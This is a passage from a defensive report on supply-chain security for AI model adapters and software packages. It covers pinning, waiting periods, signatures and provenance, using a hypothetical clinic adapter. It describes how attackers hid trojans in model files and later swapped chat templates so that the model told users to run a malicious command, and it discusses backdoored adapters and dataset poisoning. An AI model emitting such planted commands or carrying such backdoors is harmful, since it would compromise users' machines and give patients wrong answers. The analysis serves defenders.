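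Even if the clinic pins the DoseHelper adapter to the commit it tested in January, the base model can change if neither the adapter's configuration nor the clinic's code gives a revision for it. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the loader finds the base model's name in the adapter's configuration, loads that model, and applies the adapter to it.

Even a well-intentioned update to the base model could make the answers worse. Training fitted the adapter's correction BA to one particular weight matrix, W₀. If the base model's publisher replaces W₀ with W₁, the system computes W₁x + BAx, a combination nobody has trained or tested.

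Other parts need their own pins as well.

| Part | How the software usually finds it | What keeps it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | Name in the clinic's code | Commit hash |
| Base model from a hub | Name in the adapter's configuration | A separate commit hash |
| Base model behind a company's service | Model name sent with each question | A dated version, if the company offers one |
| Tokenizer | Often a separate line of code | A commit hash on that line |
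| Custom loader code | Configuration file, which may point to another repository | A commit hash for the repository that holds the code |
| Retrieval corpus | Dataset name, or a list of web links | A commit hash, plus a hash for each linked document |

It is easy to forget to pin the tokenizer as well as the model. *Software Dependencies 2.0* (Yasmin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example in which one line loads the tokenizer and the next loads the model, and neither specifies a revision. Someone who pinned only the model would still receive any later changes to the tokenizer.

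If the base model is hosted, the clinic has to rely on the company's assurance that the model hasn't changed. A dated model name should keep the same model in place, but the clinic can't check this by hashing the weights, because it never receives them.

A pinned module can also contain code that fetches an unpinned one. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) ran the security scanner Bandit on the loader code of 36,697 Hugging Face repositories for *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*. Bandit raised warning B615, which flags unpinned downloads, 3,803 times, more often than any other medium-severity warning. B615 was also the most common medium-severity warning on two other hubs, OpenCSG and ModelScope. Only 2,824 of the Hugging Face repositories had any Bandit warning, so at most 7.7% of them contain an unpinned download. A user who has pinned one of those modules has little reason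 to suspect that part of it can still change.

### The Mir2k models

The clearest malicious case on a model hub is Mir2k, the larger of the two campaigns that Düzgün found in November 2026. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the new Mir2k account created 14 repositories on 22 November. Twelve were empty and named after models that people expected other developers to release, presumably so the attacker could fill them when users came searching.

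The attacker uploaded files to the other two repositories on 22 and 24 November. Both files were GGUF models with a Windows trojan hidden after the model's data, and both had clean chat templates. The models ran normally and the trojan stayed dormant.

On 26 November the attacker replaced both templates, then replaced them again about nine hours later. ThreatRoundup reports that the first version looked for the model file in one fixed place, while the second searched more widely. The new templates told the model to begin every answer with a command that would start the trojan if a user ran it, since loading the model was not enough to start it. Düzgün found no earlier public report of an attacker hiding a program in a model file and switching on the template days later.

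The two models had 1,946 downloads between them by 27 November, and Hugging Face had disabled both by the next day. The published accounts don't separate downloads made before the change from those made after it, so they don't show how many people received a working attack.

The delay made the models harder to catch. A reviewer who read the templates on 25 November would have approved both. Before the change, only a check for stray bytes at the end of the file could have caught the trojan.

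### Pinning, waiting and automatic updates

Pinning one of these models on 24 November would have kept out the malicious template, but the trojan would still have been on the user's disk, in a file whose hash matched. A user who first pinned the model on the evening of 26 November would have pinned a version containing the working attack.

People who had downloaded the file by hand and kept it happened to be protected from the change, as were those who pinned it on the 24th.

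Waiting a few days before accepting any new version would have worked better, at least against the template change. A user with a three-day rule could not have accepted the malicious version until 29 November, by which time it was gone. The wait has to apply to each new version, not just to new repositories. But the rule would still have let in the dormant file from 22 November, because nobody reported a problem within three days.

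The wait helped only because Düzgün happened to scan the hub on the day the templates changed. If somebody has a chance p of exposing a bad version each day, independently of other days, the chance that it is still unexposed after w days is (1 − p)ʷ.

| Daily chance of exposure | Still unexposed after 7 days | Still unexposed after 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 23% |
| 1% | 93% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 99% |

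A waiting period is therefore a reasonable defence against crude malware, which security firms look for every day. It does very little against a backdoor in an adapter's weights, because hub scanners don't test for one. Before relying on a wait, the clinic should ask who will examine the module in the meantime, since there may be nobody doing this for DoseHelper.

Any system that tracked the main branch and fetched the model again after the change would have received the malicious template without anyone deciding to update. Automatic updates would not have repaired the damage either, because there was no corrected version to fetch. Hugging Face stopped new downloads, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) points out that people who already had the files kept them.

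### A connector that turned malicious

The same pattern had appeared a year earlier in software for AI agents. A package on the npm registry called postmark-mcp let agents send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service that had nothing to do with the package. The package was an MCP server, a connector that gives an agent access to an outside tool. According to Postmark, an impersonator published 15 versions that won users' trust. The next one, version 1.0.16, contained a backdoor that sent a hidden copy of every email to an outside server. Koi, which exposed the package, reports that the earlier versions worked as promised and that the attack took one added line of code.

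Pinning protects users better here than it did against Mir2k. The earlier versions appear to have been clean, so a user who had pinned version 1.0.15 could have used the connector without having any mail stolen.

The length of the wait before installing an update also matters. The attacker released version 1.0.16 on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. The entry in a public database of malicious packages, OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), dates from 26 September. A user who waited one week and then checked that database would have installed the malicious version two days before the entry appeared, but a two-week wait would have been long enough.

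The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but by then it had more than 1,643 downloads. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* notes that the deletion didn't help organisations already using the package, and repeats Koi's advice to check every update for changes.

That advice is practical for a connector. Anyone who compared versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 could have seen the new line and asked why it was there. It would also work for a chat template or a tokenizer's vocabulary, if the user's software displayed the differences. Comparing versions is harder with a GGUF file because the template sits inside a file of several gigabytes, and a changed hash doesn't show which part changed.

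Reviewers can learn little by comparing two versions of an adapter's weights. Retraining DoseHelper changes nearly every number in it, whether the pharmacist is making an honest correction or an attacker is adding a backdoor, and a reviewer can't tell which by reading the numbers. The clinic therefore has to test the new adapter almost from scratch. This is probably the largest difference between updating a module and updating ordinary software, where a small change usually takes much less work to review than the original program.

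### Corpora that change after somebody has checked them

A collection of documents can change even when its publisher does nothing. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues showed how in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2023). Many large datasets were only lists of web links. The people who compiled a list had looked at the linked pages, but later users downloaded whatever those pages contained by then. Some of the domains had expired, and anyone could buy them.

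The researchers calculated that for $60 they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images. They called this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiles the list of addresses and the person who later uses it see different content at the same address. Pinning the list to a commit hash doesn't help, because the content can change while the list stays the same.

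Their second attack targeted datasets built from regular snapshots of Wikipedia. Volunteers often undo a malicious edit within minutes, but an attacker who can predict when the snapshot process will reach an article can make the edit just before then, so that the snapshot captures it before anyone repairs the article. This work is the source of Zou and colleagues' estimate of how much of Wikipedia an attacker could poison.

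In this case pinning makes matters worse, because anyone who pinned the snapshot keeps the false version until they move to a later one, while readers of the live article soon see the corrected text.

Carlini and colleagues informed the maintainers of the affected datasets and recommended low-overhead defences. One was to publish a hash with each link, so that users could reject a page that had changed. This check also rejects pages with harmless changes, and a dataset loses more of its contents every year as websites change or disappear. For Wikipedia, they suggested saving the articles in an unpredictable order, or giving volunteers time to undo bad edits before finalising the snapshot.

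Their experiments concerned training data, but a retrieval corpus built from links has the same weakness, and an attack on it takes effect sooner because nobody has to train a model first. The clinic can avoid the first attack by storing the documents instead of links to them. It should then record the date of its copy, so that somebody knows when the guidelines need replacing.

### How often people pin and how often modules change

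Direct figures on how many projects pin their modules are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from Yasmin and colleagues, who studied 401 fairly popular open-source projects that rely on pre-trained models. Ordinary software normally lists its dependencies in one file, which a package manager uses to install them. In these projects, developers had scattered the models' names across source code, configuration files and written instructions, with what the researchers call "limited version control". Only 21.2% of the projects documented their models outside the code.

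A team without a complete list of its modules will struggle to pin them all. More than half of the projects used several models, which makes the task harder. The sample covers public code from early 2024. Hospitals and banks may be more careful, but public code doesn't show whether they are.

Publishers don't make changes easy to notice. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports that only 3,471 of the changes it examined appeared as version identifiers in the models' names, and describes the share of implicit versions as high. A user would have had to look through the repository's history to find the implicit versions.

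The same study found that many publishers put a new release in a separate repository instead of replacing the old files, which reduces the danger of silent updates. Software that fetches the old name keeps getting the old model, though its users may never hear about the new release.

The number of commits is a poor measure of how often a module's behaviour changes. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (2023) found a slight rise over time in the average number of commits per model, but traced most of the extremely high counts to software that saved the model automatically during training. The median commit changed two files, which might be only a description and a picture.

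A clinic can check whether an update matters by comparing each file's hash with the previous version's. If the hashes of the weights, configuration, tokenizer, template and code are unchanged, the publisher has probably changed only the description, and the clinic can pin the new version without repeating its tests.

### What pinning costs

If the clinic pins DoseHelper and checks for new versions every 90 days, staff will first see a correction an average of 45 days after its release, and testing will add to the delay. This hardly matters for a change in wording, but if the correction fixes a dose limit that has turned out to be too high, the delay could do more harm than the attack the pin was meant to prevent.

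Whether it is riskier to pin a module to one version or to accept updates automatically depends on the module. Guidelines on drug doses change, so a pinned adapter on that subject gradually becomes wrong even if nobody attacks it. An adapter that formats discharge letters can probably stay pinned for a year without much loss.

The software that loads the module needs a different policy, because its updates often close security holes. GitLab's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) gives a critical rating to the Transformers flaw that let a model run its publisher's code with the custom-code setting off, and lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, describes a less serious flaw in the same library, which copied one of a model's custom code files to a user's disk before the user declined to trust the code, but didn't run it.

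A clinic that froze its whole system in January, library included, would still have had the critical flaw in the summer. Pinning the adapter would have protected the clinic only as long as it loaded nothing else. A better policy is to pin the modules tightly, update the library promptly, and rerun the tests on DoseHelper after each library update, since the software around the adapter has changed. Custom loader code complicates this policy because it comes with the module, so pinning the module also freezes the loader's bugs. The clinic then has to choose between old code with known faults and new code that nobody has reviewed.

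Pinning a module to a fixed version works best when someone is responsible for changing that version. That person needs to hear about urgent corrections before the next 90-day check and to have a fixed set of test questions for comparing the old and new versions. They also need to know that the correction came from the pharmacist, which a signed version history could help establish.

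## Incidents in open-source package registries

Anyone can publish a package of code on npm, the main registry for JavaScript, or PyPI, the main one for Python. Installing a package also installs every package it depends on. The record of attacks on these registries goes back to 2015, and investigators have reconstructed some of the attacks minute by minute. No comparable record exists for knowledge modules, so attacks on package registries are the best available guide to how attackers get in and how long they stay.

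### Counts of malicious packages

In *Backstabber's Knife Collection*, Ohm, Plate and colleagues (2020) identified 469 malicious packages from advisories and research blogs. The registries had already deleted most of them, so the researchers could recover the code of only 174, published between 2015 and 2019. Of these, 61% used typosquatting, which means giving a package a name that people could mistake for a popular one's. The next most common method was infecting an existing package.

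The packages stayed available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days. A few very long cases, the longest lasting 1,216 days, raised the average.

There were probably far fewer attackers than packages. Ohm and colleagues found that 157 of the 174 malicious packages belonged to 21 clusters that shared code or depended on one another. If each cluster and each of the 17 remaining packages was a separate campaign, the collection covers about 38 campaigns, the largest of which contributed 36 packages.

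Newer totals are much larger. Brown and Harush Kadouri (2023) announced the Open Source Security Foundation's (OpenSSF) public collection of reports, to which Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now contributes. The table compares the count by AWS (2026) with counts from Sonatype (2026), a security firm; OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026); and ReversingLabs, as reported in Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

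| Source | Period | Malicious packages |
|---|---|---|
| ReversingLabs, in Security Boulevard | 2025 | over 10,000 |
| Sonatype | 2017 to March 2026 | 1,346,867 |
| AWS | Up to 13 May 2026 | 188,550 |
| OpenSourceMalware | Up to May 2026 | about 161,000 |

Sonatype's count for 2025 alone was 454,648, about 45 times the ReversingLabs figure. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 454,000+ Malicious Open Source Packages* explains much of the gap. Sonatype classed 56% of its total as "repository abuse", such as packages full of spam links, and another 28% as potentially unwanted, such as empty packages. That leaves about 73,000, still seven times the ReversingLabs figure. As with the scans of model hubs, these totals are misleading when quoted without their definitions.

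The share of uploads that are malicious is more useful than a total. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or roughly one in every 1,000 checked. The true share was higher if the scanner missed any. It also raised about two false alarms a day, so more than half of its flags were correct. That is a far higher share than an adapter detector would achieve on the imaginary hub with ten poisoned adapters in 100,000, partly because malware was ten times as common among the PyPI packages.

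Attackers still create most malicious packages from scratch, but takeovers of trusted packages are growing. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Malware in Open Source Ecosystems Becomes Largest Threat to Supply Chains* (2026) cites a study by the security firm Endor Labs in which 92% of npm account takeovers happened in 2025. In OpenSourceMalware's data, takeovers made up less than 10% of weekly reports for most of early 2026, then rose sharply in March and May.

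Better account security may reduce malware in package registries. Malware detections on PyPI fell substantially in 2025, which ReversingLabs attributes to mandatory multi-factor login and stricter publishing controls, according to Expert Insights' *73% Surge in Malicious Open-Source Packages Signals Supply Chain Trust Crisis*. The improvement may not have lasted, because OpenSourceMalware found that the number of malicious packages grew by a larger percentage on PyPI than on npm in early 2026.

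### Trust that attackers earned

In 2018 a stranger gained control of event-stream, an npm package, by asking its developer to hand it over. Ohm and colleagues report that 1,600 other packages used it and that it averaged 1.5 million downloads a week. The new owner made event-stream depend on a second package that contained encrypted code. The code could decrypt itself only inside a bitcoin wallet called Copay and did nothing elsewhere. The code was active for about six weeks before a developer exposed it.

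The attacker didn't need to steal a password. If the pharmacist grew tired of maintaining DoseHelper and gave it to a helpful volunteer, the name, account and history would stay the same, and the clinic might never learn that someone else was now responsible for the doses.

Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years contributing useful work to XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, and became a maintainer. In February 2024 this person released a version with a backdoor that could give the attacker control of a computer through SSH, the standard program for remote login. The release's build script differed from the one in the public source code and assembled the backdoor from files that looked like test data. Anyone who reviewed only the public source would have missed the altered script.

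The XZ backdoor lasted about five weeks. It reached test editions of several Linux systems but few of the stable ones that most servers run. The attacker's good record was genuine, so the pharmacist's two good years with DoseHelper are stronger evidence of competence than of good intentions.

### Compromised build systems

Ultralytics publishes a widely used Python package for image recognition. In December 2024 an attacker exploited the automated process that built the package's releases to insert a cryptocurrency miner. The first bad release stayed on PyPI for about 12 hours. The project's public source code never contained the miner, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. Days later the attacker published more bad releases using an old PyPI access token that nobody had revoked.

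Attackers compromised another AI package, LiteLLM, twice in 2026. LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to more than 100 language models, so a machine that runs it may hold the access keys for many of them. The first attack came through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's build system ran without pinning its version. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) explains that every step of the build shared one environment, so a compromised Trivy could read the credentials that LiteLLM used to publish releases. On 24 March the attackers used those credentials to publish two versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials from anyone who installed them.

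Google Cloud links a group called TeamPCP to a series of such attacks on PyPI, npm and Docker Hub between February and May. OpenSourceMalware attributes the Trivy compromise to the same group.

Estimates of how long the first LiteLLM attack lasted differ. Dholakia and Jaff, who run the company, put it at about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI keeps the records, and its duration is more consistent with the download count. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, there would be only 68,000 installs in 40 minutes, even if every one fetched a bad version.

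The same figures give a rare estimate of how common pinning is. Over 152 minutes there would normally be about 258,000 installs, and 119,000 is 46% of that. PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installs were unpinned and automatically took the newest version. This is a share of installs, not users, and automated systems that reinstall everything for each test run are counted many times. It still suggests that unpinned installs are common even among professional developers, who have had good tools for pinning for years.

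Ofonagoro (2026), in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*, reports that the March releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. By the time of that report, LiteLLM had rebuilt its release process with isolated environments and stronger security checks, in use from 30 March (LiteLLM, *Security Update*, 2026).

The second attack was possible because in May the company had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that staff noticed and removed the file but didn't revoke the key. In October an attacker used it to get into the company's tools. According to Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, the attacker used this access to steal three GitHub tokens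 and, on 21 October, publish a malicious release from LiteLLM's own pipeline. The release stayed on PyPI for about two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models the credentials could access.

These two cases show a direct risk to anyone who loads knowledge modules. A clinic could choose a sound adapter, check its hash and test every dose, and still have its credentials stolen through the package that connects its programs to the model.

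### Attacks that spread by themselves

In September and November 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm in two waves. The self-replicating malware stole developers' credentials and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. By ReversingLabs' count, the two waves compromised more than 1,000 packages, and the larger campaign exposed an estimated 25,000 GitHub repositories.

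A descendant named ChainDrop spread faster. On 4 August 2026 an attacker took over the GitHub account of keyv's developer and released an infected version of the storage package, which has over 150 million downloads a week, through the project's normal process. In *ChainDrop npm Worm*, Likhith (2026) of the security firm StepSecurity counted 444 infected packages and 2,212 infected versions in under four hours, with the total still rising. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) lists packages linked to the delivery company Deliveroo and the photo editor Picsart among the victims. Two days later, CSA Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) gave a lower figure of more than 1,300 versions.

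Registry staff began removing infected versions within about an hour of the first release, and keyv was back to a safe version after about an hour and 40 minutes, but the worm had spread to other packages within minutes. ChainDrop also planted files in the keyv repository that ran the worm when someone opened the project in certain coding tools, including an AI coding agent, so a developer could become infected without installing the package.

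An adapter that contains only numbers can't spread like this by itself. But a worm on a developer's computer could steal a Hugging Face token as easily as an npm one, then use it to replace the developer's published models. No account of ChainDrop describes this, though the worm would need only a small change to do it.

### Who noticed, and how

People found several of these attacks through unintended side effects. The event-stream code used an outdated encryption function, which produced a warning in another tool, and a developer traced the warning to its source. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ backdoor while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual. A user noticed that the Ultralytics package on PyPI didn't match the public source.

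Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the March attack on LiteLLM, according to InfoQ's *PyPI Supply Chain Attack Compromises LiteLLM, Enabling the Exfiltration of Sensitive Information* (2026). *LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) adds that the company hadn't chosen to install LiteLLM. A plugin for a coding program had pulled it in as a dependency. A bug in the malware made it copy its own process until the computer ran out of memory. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* (2026) argues that without the bug, nobody would have noticed the theft and it would still be going on.

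Better-written malware might have lasted longer in LiteLLM, but probably not for months. PyPI received 13 user reports, the first 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and security firms closely watch new releases of popular packages. StepSecurity's monitoring flagged the ChainDrop releases within minutes, and the first public alarm came 43 minutes after the infected version of keyv appeared.

*Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) describes eight malicious npm packages that attackers had published since August 2023. They had about 40,000 downloads in over three years, fewer than the second LiteLLM attack had in two hours. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), a detection study that assembled 9,552 malicious PyPI packages, assumes that popular packages are less likely to be malicious because their many users would quickly notice malicious code.

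This difference affects how well a waiting period works. PyPI recommends that developers consider refusing releases that are less than, for example, three days old. That rule would have kept out both LiteLLM attacks, the first Ultralytics release and the infected keyv. It would not have stopped event-stream or XZ, which went undetected for weeks, or most of the packages that Ohm and colleagues dated. DoseHelper, with its few dozen users, is more like the obscure npm packages than like keyv.

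### What packages and modules have in common

Package registries and model hubs both let strangers publish with little review. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) describes npm, which has over 3.57 million packages, as having minimal gatekeeping. Scanners for npm, like those for models and agent skills, have trouble telling malicious packages from benign ones because both call the same operating system functions.

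Users of packages and knowledge modules both trust names, which attackers can imitate. The typosquats in the 2020 collection differed from their targets by a median of one character, and PoisonGPT's account name also differed from its target by one character. Publishers of packages and modules can also be deceived. Adventures in Nodeland describes how, in March 2026, an attacker posing as a real company tricked the maintainer of axios, an npm package with over 100 million weekly downloads. Someone then published a version containing a trojan. A pharmacist who publishes a module would be no better prepared for such an attack than this professional programmer was.

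Automatic updates and hidden dependencies spread bad versions of both packages and modules. FutureSearch received LiteLLM through a plugin, much as a clinic receives whatever base model DoseHelper's configuration specifies. Chains of packages are usually longer than chains of modules, but they are better documented. Developers pin packages with a lock file, which lists the exact version of every package in the chain, including indirect dependencies, whereas a merged model contains no such list.

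### Where the comparison fails

Investigators can read a package's code once they suspect it is malicious. Likhith compared the infected version of keyv with the previous one and found two added files and one edited file, with the rest identical byte for byte. By that evening, Likhith had published what the worm stole, how it spread and which versions to remove. An expert with DoseHelper's weights could not produce a similar list of the wrong answers it might give.

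Readable code helps less before anyone suspects a problem. Nobody caught event-stream or XZ in time by reading the code, and 49% of the packages that Ohm and colleagues examined contained disguised code. But disguised code is a warning sign, and it helped StepSecurity recognise the ChainDrop releases. An adapter's weights are unreadable whether or not anyone has tampered with them, so their unreadability isn't a sign of tampering.

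Malicious packages also tend to act early, and 56% of those in the 2020 collection ran their malicious code during installation. A scanner can therefore install a package on an isolated computer and watch what it does. Packages that check a condition first are more relevant to modules. About 41% of the collection did this, checking for example the operating system or the balance of a wallet. The malicious code in event-stream was in effect a backdoor triggered by one program, and it lasted six weeks in a package with over a million weekly downloads. A backdoor with a rare trigger could easily last longer in an adapter with 80 downloads.

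Malicious packages and poisoned adapters differ most in their side effects. A warning message, a slow login and a crashed computer all came from extra code, which a poisoned adapter doesn't run. Multiplying by the adapter's matrices takes the same time and memory whatever numbers they contain. Unless the adapter causes an agent to misuse its tools, the model's answers are the only evidence of the poisoning.

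This also makes recovery harder. After the LiteLLM attacks, users could remove the package, replace every credential on the affected machines and check for signs of misuse. This is a lot of work, but changing a stolen password makes it useless to the thief. Removing DoseHelper would prevent further wrong answers but would not correct the ones staff had already followed. The clinic could identify the affected patients only if it had kept the questions and answers, along with the hash of the adapter that produced each answer.

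## Signing and provenance records in practice

With a traditional signature, the pharmacist would have to keep a secret key safe for years, and the clinic would have to find the matching public key and confirm that it belonged to the pharmacist. Most people who publish code never managed this reliably, so package registries have moved to signatures tied to a login. The same tools now exist for models.

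### How identity-based signing works

Suppose the pharmacist signs DoseHelper with Sigstore, the system behind the newer signatures on npm and PyPI. As Sigstore describes it, the signing program creates a new private key for making signatures and a matching public key for checking them. The pharmacist logs in to an email account, and the login service issues a token that confirms the address. The program sends the token and the public key to a certificate authority called Fulcio, which checks the token and returns a certificate linking the key to the address. According to Sigstore's *Fulcio*, the certificate is valid for ten minutes. The program signs the adapter's hash, deletes the private key, and records the hash, signature and certificate in a public log that nobody can edit.

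The certificate has long expired by the time the clinic checks the signature, but the log entry's timestamp shows that the signing took place within its ten-minute lifetime. Sigstore's *Security model* acknowledges that the log's operator could fake a timestamp more easily over a short period than over a long one, and that the log should be trusted long-term only if someone monitors it.

A thief who searches the pharmacist's laptop the next day will find no signing key. To sign as the pharmacist, they would have to take over the email account. Their signature would appear in the public log, where the pharmacist could notice it, but few people who share adapters are likely to watch a log for their own address.

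The clinic also has to specify whose signature it expects. Anyone with an email account can get a certificate, including the publisher of the hyphenated Dose-Helper, so checking only that a signature is valid does almost nothing to show that a module is genuine.

### What a provenance attestation contains

An attestation is a signed statement about a file. The common format, in-toto, has a subject (the file's name and hash), a label for the kind of statement, and the statement itself. A project can also use in-toto to list in advance its release steps and who may carry out each one, so users can check for missing steps.

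Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a framework that defines what a provenance statement should contain. According to SLSA (2026), the statement identifies the build service, the source it built from and the settings it used. For DoseHelper, a good statement would give the hashes of the adapter, base model and training data, the exact version of the training script, and the service that ran the training.

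SLSA's build levels describe how hard a provenance statement is to fake. Level 1 requires only that a statement exists, so whoever made the adapter could write it by hand. At level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the statement. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds, so that one build can't tamper with another or reach the signing key. Most adapters are made on someone's own computer or a rented machine, which would leave them at level 1 at best.

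A provenance statement can be slightly wrong even when nobody meant to deceive. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) found packages whose recorded source version was not the one that produced the file. This often happened when an automated release process edited the source before publishing, but the record still listed the version that had started the process.

### Genuine signatures on old files

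An old version's signature stays valid after a better version comes out. Suppose the January version of DoseHelper gave a dose limit that was too high and the pharmacist corrected it in March. An attacker who controls a download server could keep sending the January file, and its signature would still pass verification.

The Update Framework (TUF), which Sigstore uses to distribute its own root certificates, guards against this. A project that uses TUF publishes several small signed files next to its downloads. The targets file lists the hash of every current download. The snapshot file gives the current version number of the targets file, and the timestamp file identifies the latest snapshot. The timestamp file expires quickly, so the project has to keep signing a new one.

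The user's software reads the timestamp file first. It rejects the file if it has expired or has a lower version number than the last one the software accepted. It then checks the snapshot file against the timestamp file, the targets file against the snapshot file, and the download against the targets file. If an attacker replays the complete set of January files in March, the timestamp file fails both tests. When someone installs the software for the first time, it has no earlier version number to compare, so only the expiry date protects them from this attack.

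TUF also limits the damage from a stolen key. Its root file lists which keys may sign each of the other files. The timestamp key has to stay online, where a thief is most likely to reach it, but it can't approve a new adapter. At worst, the thief could use it to keep users on a version they already have.

### Why PGP signatures failed

PyPI used to let publishers attach signatures made with PGP, an older system based on long-lived keys. Stufft (2023) explains in *Removing PGP from PyPI* why the registry dropped them. Over three years, 1,069 keys had produced about 50,000 signatures. About 30% of the keys were missing from the major public key servers, and nearly half of the rest couldn't be meaningfully verified, which left only 36% that could be. Even if those keys had made all 50,000 signatures, the signatures would have covered only 0.3% of the files uploaded in that time.

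Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024) found similar problems elsewhere. Their paper, *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, reports the main published measurement that includes Hugging Face. The table gives their 2023 results for projects with at least five versions.

| Registry | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | 97.1% | 72.9% |
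| Docker Hub (container images) | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (commits to models) | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Maven Central requires signatures, which explains its high share of signed packages. Docker Hub's own signing tool prevents publishers from uploading a bad signature. Hugging Face had neither a requirement nor a dedicated tool. Of its roughly two million commits, 296 had a valid signature, or about one in 6,800.

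Hugging Face collected its users' public keys but did not publish them, and it declined to give them to Schorlemmer and colleagues, who had to rely on the "verified" label on the website instead. A user who relies on that label is trusting Hugging Face rather than the publisher. A signature on a commit covers only that change, and publishers could mix signed and unsigned commits in one repository.

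One study tested whether 16 events affected signing rates. Changes in a registry's own policy did, but famous attacks such as SolarWinds, US government guidance and new industry standards did not. Outside Maven Central, a project that had signed once was about 40 times as likely as average to sign again, so the main obstacle seems to be signing for the first time.

### How many packages have attestations

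npm introduced Sigstore-based attestations in 2023 and PyPI followed in 2024, according to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026). Both registries made them easy to produce through trusted publishing, in which the registry accepts uploads from one particular automated workflow instead of from anyone with a password or token. Trail of Bits' *Attestations* (2024) notes that publishers who already used this arrangement on PyPI would probably not have to change anything.

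The figures for adoption range from 2% to about half.

| What was counted | Share with an attestation or similar record |
|---|---|
| All files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 | 17% |
| Packages on four registries, latest release | 2.0% to 6.6%, depending on the registry |
| Popular npm packages that release regularly | 51% |
| Randomly chosen npm packages that release regularly | 26% |

The 17% figure, from PyPI (2025), is based on uploads, so a project that releases every day has far more weight than one that releases once a year. PyPI also counted more than 50,000 projects using trusted publishing. The lowest figures, from Solarin and colleagues, count every package once, including abandoned ones. The npm figures, from Santos-Grueiro's *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026), leave out packages that rarely release anything. An obscure package with occasional updates, the closest match to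 DoseHelper, probably has no attestation.

### How many users check them

An attestation protects only people whose software checks it. Since November 2025, pnpm, a program that installs npm packages, has had an optional setting that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier release of the same package. If a package normally has attestations and a new version arrives without one, somebody may have uploaded it with a stolen password. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories that had turned the setting on, very few for a registry with millions of packages. The count excludes private code and other tools.

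pnpm's setting can block legitimate releases. In 2023 the developers of semver, which has about a billion downloads a week, fixed a security flaw and then published the same fix by hand for users of an older version. That manual release had no attestation, so pnpm treats it as a possible takeover. When Santos-Grueiro tried to install the 1,000 most popular npm packages with the setting on, 16 failed, 14 of them because of this release. Among recently updated packages, 7.6% failed. More than a third of the repositories that use the setting have exempted at least one release from it.

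Santos-Grueiro also reconstructed 12 attacks that used stolen credentials and involved 41 malicious releases. The setting would have flagged 17 of these releases. The others belonged to packages that had never had attestations, so the lack of attestations in the malicious releases was not a change. LiteLLM also had no earlier attestations when it was attacked in March 2026. In a wider census of npm attacks, only 17.5% of the attacked packages had earlier evidence to compare with.

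The attackers behind 15 of the 17 flagged releases also had enough access to get past the check. In most cases the setting only tests whether an attestation exists, so one from the attacker's own repository would have been enough. Waiting one day before installing anything new would have kept out 36 of the 41 releases, so for popular packages a short wait would have been more effective than the signed records.

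A stricter check would compare the exact identity that signed each release with the one that signed the last, and raise an alarm if they differ. Santos-Grueiro tested this on 165 packages with at least two such signatures, and 76% triggered at least one alarm. Most of the alarms were harmless, because the certificate includes the source code's branch or version label, which often changes with every release. Ignoring that label cut the share of packages with alarms to 14%. A check on DoseHelper should likewise compare the parts of the identity that ought to stay the same, such as the account and the workflow.

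Lock files could make this kind of check more common, since Python's new lock file format can store attestation data with each pinned package. snarky.ca's *Why pylock.toml includes digital attestations* discusses an attacker who uploaded malicious releases of a project directly to PyPI. It argues that people with such a lock file would have noticed a problem if the project had been using trusted publishing with attestations. Without attestations for earlier releases, they would have had nothing to compare the malicious ones with.

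### Malicious releases with valid provenance

All of these checks look for something missing or changed. An attacker who takes over a project's normal release process gets genuine records automatically.

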